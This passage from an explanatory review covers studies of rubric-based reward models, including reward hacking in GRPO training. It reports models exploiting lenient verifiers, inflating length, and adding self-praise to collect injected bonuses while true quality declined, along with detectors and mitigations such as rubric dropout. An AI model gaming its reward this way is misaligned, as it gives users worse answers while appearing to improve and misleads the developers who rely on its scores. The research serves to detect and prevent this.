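The rubric resisted the bias because its discrimination criterion measures *how much* a recommendation depends on gender but not which gender it favors. Suppose the jobs are nurse and plumber, and the model recommends plumber when it doesn't know the person's gender. Recommending nurse then scores 3 out of 4 on the criterion, whether the person is Sarah or Michael, and recommending plumber scores 0. A positive weight therefore favors nurse for both people and a negative weight favors plumber for both, so no weight can favor nurse for Sarah and plumber for Michael. Gaebler and colleagues point out that the reward could still learn the stereotype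 through other criteria that correlate with it.

The comparison also gave the rubric an advantage. The ordinary reward models were trained on 400 job preferences, while the rubric reward used 200 of them and about 600 unaltered rankings from the other tasks, which may have helped keep its weights from shifting. The same restriction would also stop a rubric from learning a *legitimate* preference that its criteria can't express.

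### What happens under stronger optimization

Gaebler and colleagues list three main limits of their method. Training may push a model toward behaviors that the rubric omits. Scoring errors affect both the weights and the choice of replies. The researchers also did no *on-policy* training, in which a model learns from scores on replies it has just written. Their models imitated the best of at most nine prepared replies, so they had little opportunity to find new ways to score well.

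In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied *reward hacking* in on-policy training, which occurs when training raises the reward without improving what the reward is supposed to measure. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. A language model called the *verifier* marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), samples several replies to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

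Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models graded the policy's replies on the same criteria. The *exploitation rate* is calculated over the criteria that the verifier credits but did not credit at the previous check. It is the weighted share of these that all three panel members reject. If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40 percent.

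| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medical | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 76% | 92% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench before training | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| HealthBench at its best | 0.293 | 0.319 |
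| HealthBench at the end | 0.277 | 0.316 |

HealthBench is a separate test of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. During training with the weak verifier, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then fell while the training reward kept rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar increase in exploitation.

The verifiers tended to give credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or merely stayed on topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both made the different types in nearly the same proportions.

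Better verification solved only part of the problem. After medical training with the strong verifier, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's replies on 78.4 percent when it judged without the rubric. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

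The rubrics' design may explain this. About 90 percent of their weight went to criteria that rewarded a reply for including something, such as a fact or a safety warning, and less than 9 percent went to criteria that rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for the first kind and fell slightly for the second. The average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these are correlations and that they ran each configuration only once.

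A rubric can also contain criteria that are wrong. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had language models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. In 8 to 26 percent of 150 cases, depending on the model, the rubric let an unsupported answer score at least as high as an honest one. These rates are rough, since changing only the final check on one set of 45 harder cases moved the result from 33 to 76 percent.

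### Quality, bias and noise

With a real judge, nobody knows how much of a score reflects quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score as

J = r_true + B + ε,

where r_true is the reply's true quality, B is the judge's bias and ε is noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of B while true quality stays flat or falls.

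To make the bias visible, the researchers added a known bias to the reward. One judge scored each reply on the rubric. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward if the reply contained a single irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the total reward while tracking the two parts separately. They tried four features on each of two tasks, and the model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs.

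| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

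An odds ratio above 1 means that successful replies had the feature more often than unsuccessful ones. Hacking generally began earlier when the ratio was higher. This is probably because training on successful replies also reinforces the features that accompany them, so the policy produces those features more often and receives the bonus sooner.

Self-praise took the longest to emerge but did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. Because the bonus was artificial, these results show what a bias of a given size can do, but not how large the biases of ordinary judges are.

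The researchers knew when hacking began in these experiments, so they could use them to test a detector. A language-model agent that could read the training logs, but not the separate scores, identified the start of hacking to within 16 steps in five of the six runs.

### The connection to concept leakage

None of these studies measured concept leakage, so the connection is an inference. If the score for "follows the instructions" rises with self-praise but the true labels don't, the score carries information about something other than whether the response follows the instructions. Yes-or-no verdicts, like those from Mahmoud and colleagues' verifiers, don't prevent this, because the verifiers' errors followed patterns.

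Concept scores can correlate with length without leakage. In the medical runs, the share of criteria for including content that a reply met correlated at 0.525 with its length, among replies to the same prompt. A longer reply is more likely to list three symptoms, for example, so accurate labels would also correlate somewhat with length. The credits that the panel rejected are better evidence of a problem in the scores.

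In image classifiers, training on the final output teaches the encoder to put extra information into its concept scores. A rubric's judge doesn't change during training, but the policy learns to exploit whatever extra information the judge's scores contain. When several replies meet a criterion about equally well, a small bias toward length or self-praise decides which one scores highest, and GRPO makes that kind of reply more common.

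Keeping the preference data out of the concept scorer, the main precaution suggested earlier for reward models, therefore doesn't prevent this. Leakage measured on ordinary replies may also understate the risk, because the policy moves toward the replies on which the concept scores are most misleading. Testers should repeat the measurements on the policy's own replies at several points in training.

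### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A developer who notices that replies are getting longer might subtract a length penalty from the reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this with an ordinary reward model and a 3-billion-parameter policy. The penalty shortened the replies as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and answered open-ended factual questions less accurately. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused both changes.

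Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of replies can't distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem to another feature. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none included the evidence needed to make this distinction. They recommend optimizing at least two different policies against the corrected reward, then checking the policies' replies for length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness.

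ArmoRM's verbosity correction is vulnerable to this problem because its designers calculated it on a fixed dataset. Changing a single weight in a rubric could have the same effect. Gaebler and colleagues found that the other behaviors they measured stayed fairly stable after such changes, but their test was mild because it only involved choosing among a few prepared replies.

### Rubric dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward harder to exploit by removing a random share of each prompt's criteria at every training step. Within a step, all replies to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

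Randomly dropping criteria scales a reply's expected advantage over its group by a constant factor, but makes the advantage noisier when it depends on few criteria. Suppose one reply leads by a full point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of removal, both replies keep an average lead of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and only 0.16 for the second. The model should therefore be slower to learn tricks that satisfy one criterion than to improve generally. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as intuition.

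The trained models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the models on separate benchmarks. The table shows the results from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the largest model.

| | Medical, full rubric | Medical, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score during training | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
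| Average score, steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Criteria that only the training judge credited | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the science runs, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with dropout. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout to step 600. Dropout is therefore most useful when the developer can't tell when to stop, for instance because a stronger judge is too expensive to run often. In the medical runs, removing 20 to 50 percent of the criteria did at least as well as removing none, and removing 60 percent did slightly worse.

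Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because one can keep rewarding a trick after the other is dropped. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further. A bias that affects every criterion would presumably remain under both versions. For example, if the judge scores long replies higher on every criterion, length raises the reward whichever criteria are kept.

Developers can also repair a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model looks for poor replies that satisfy every criterion and another revises the criteria to catch them, for up to seven rounds. The resulting rubrics identified the better of two replies 77.1 percent of the time, versus 74.0 percent for the best earlier method. This can fill gaps in the criteria, but a judge that favors length or self-praise can still apply the repaired criteria with that bias.
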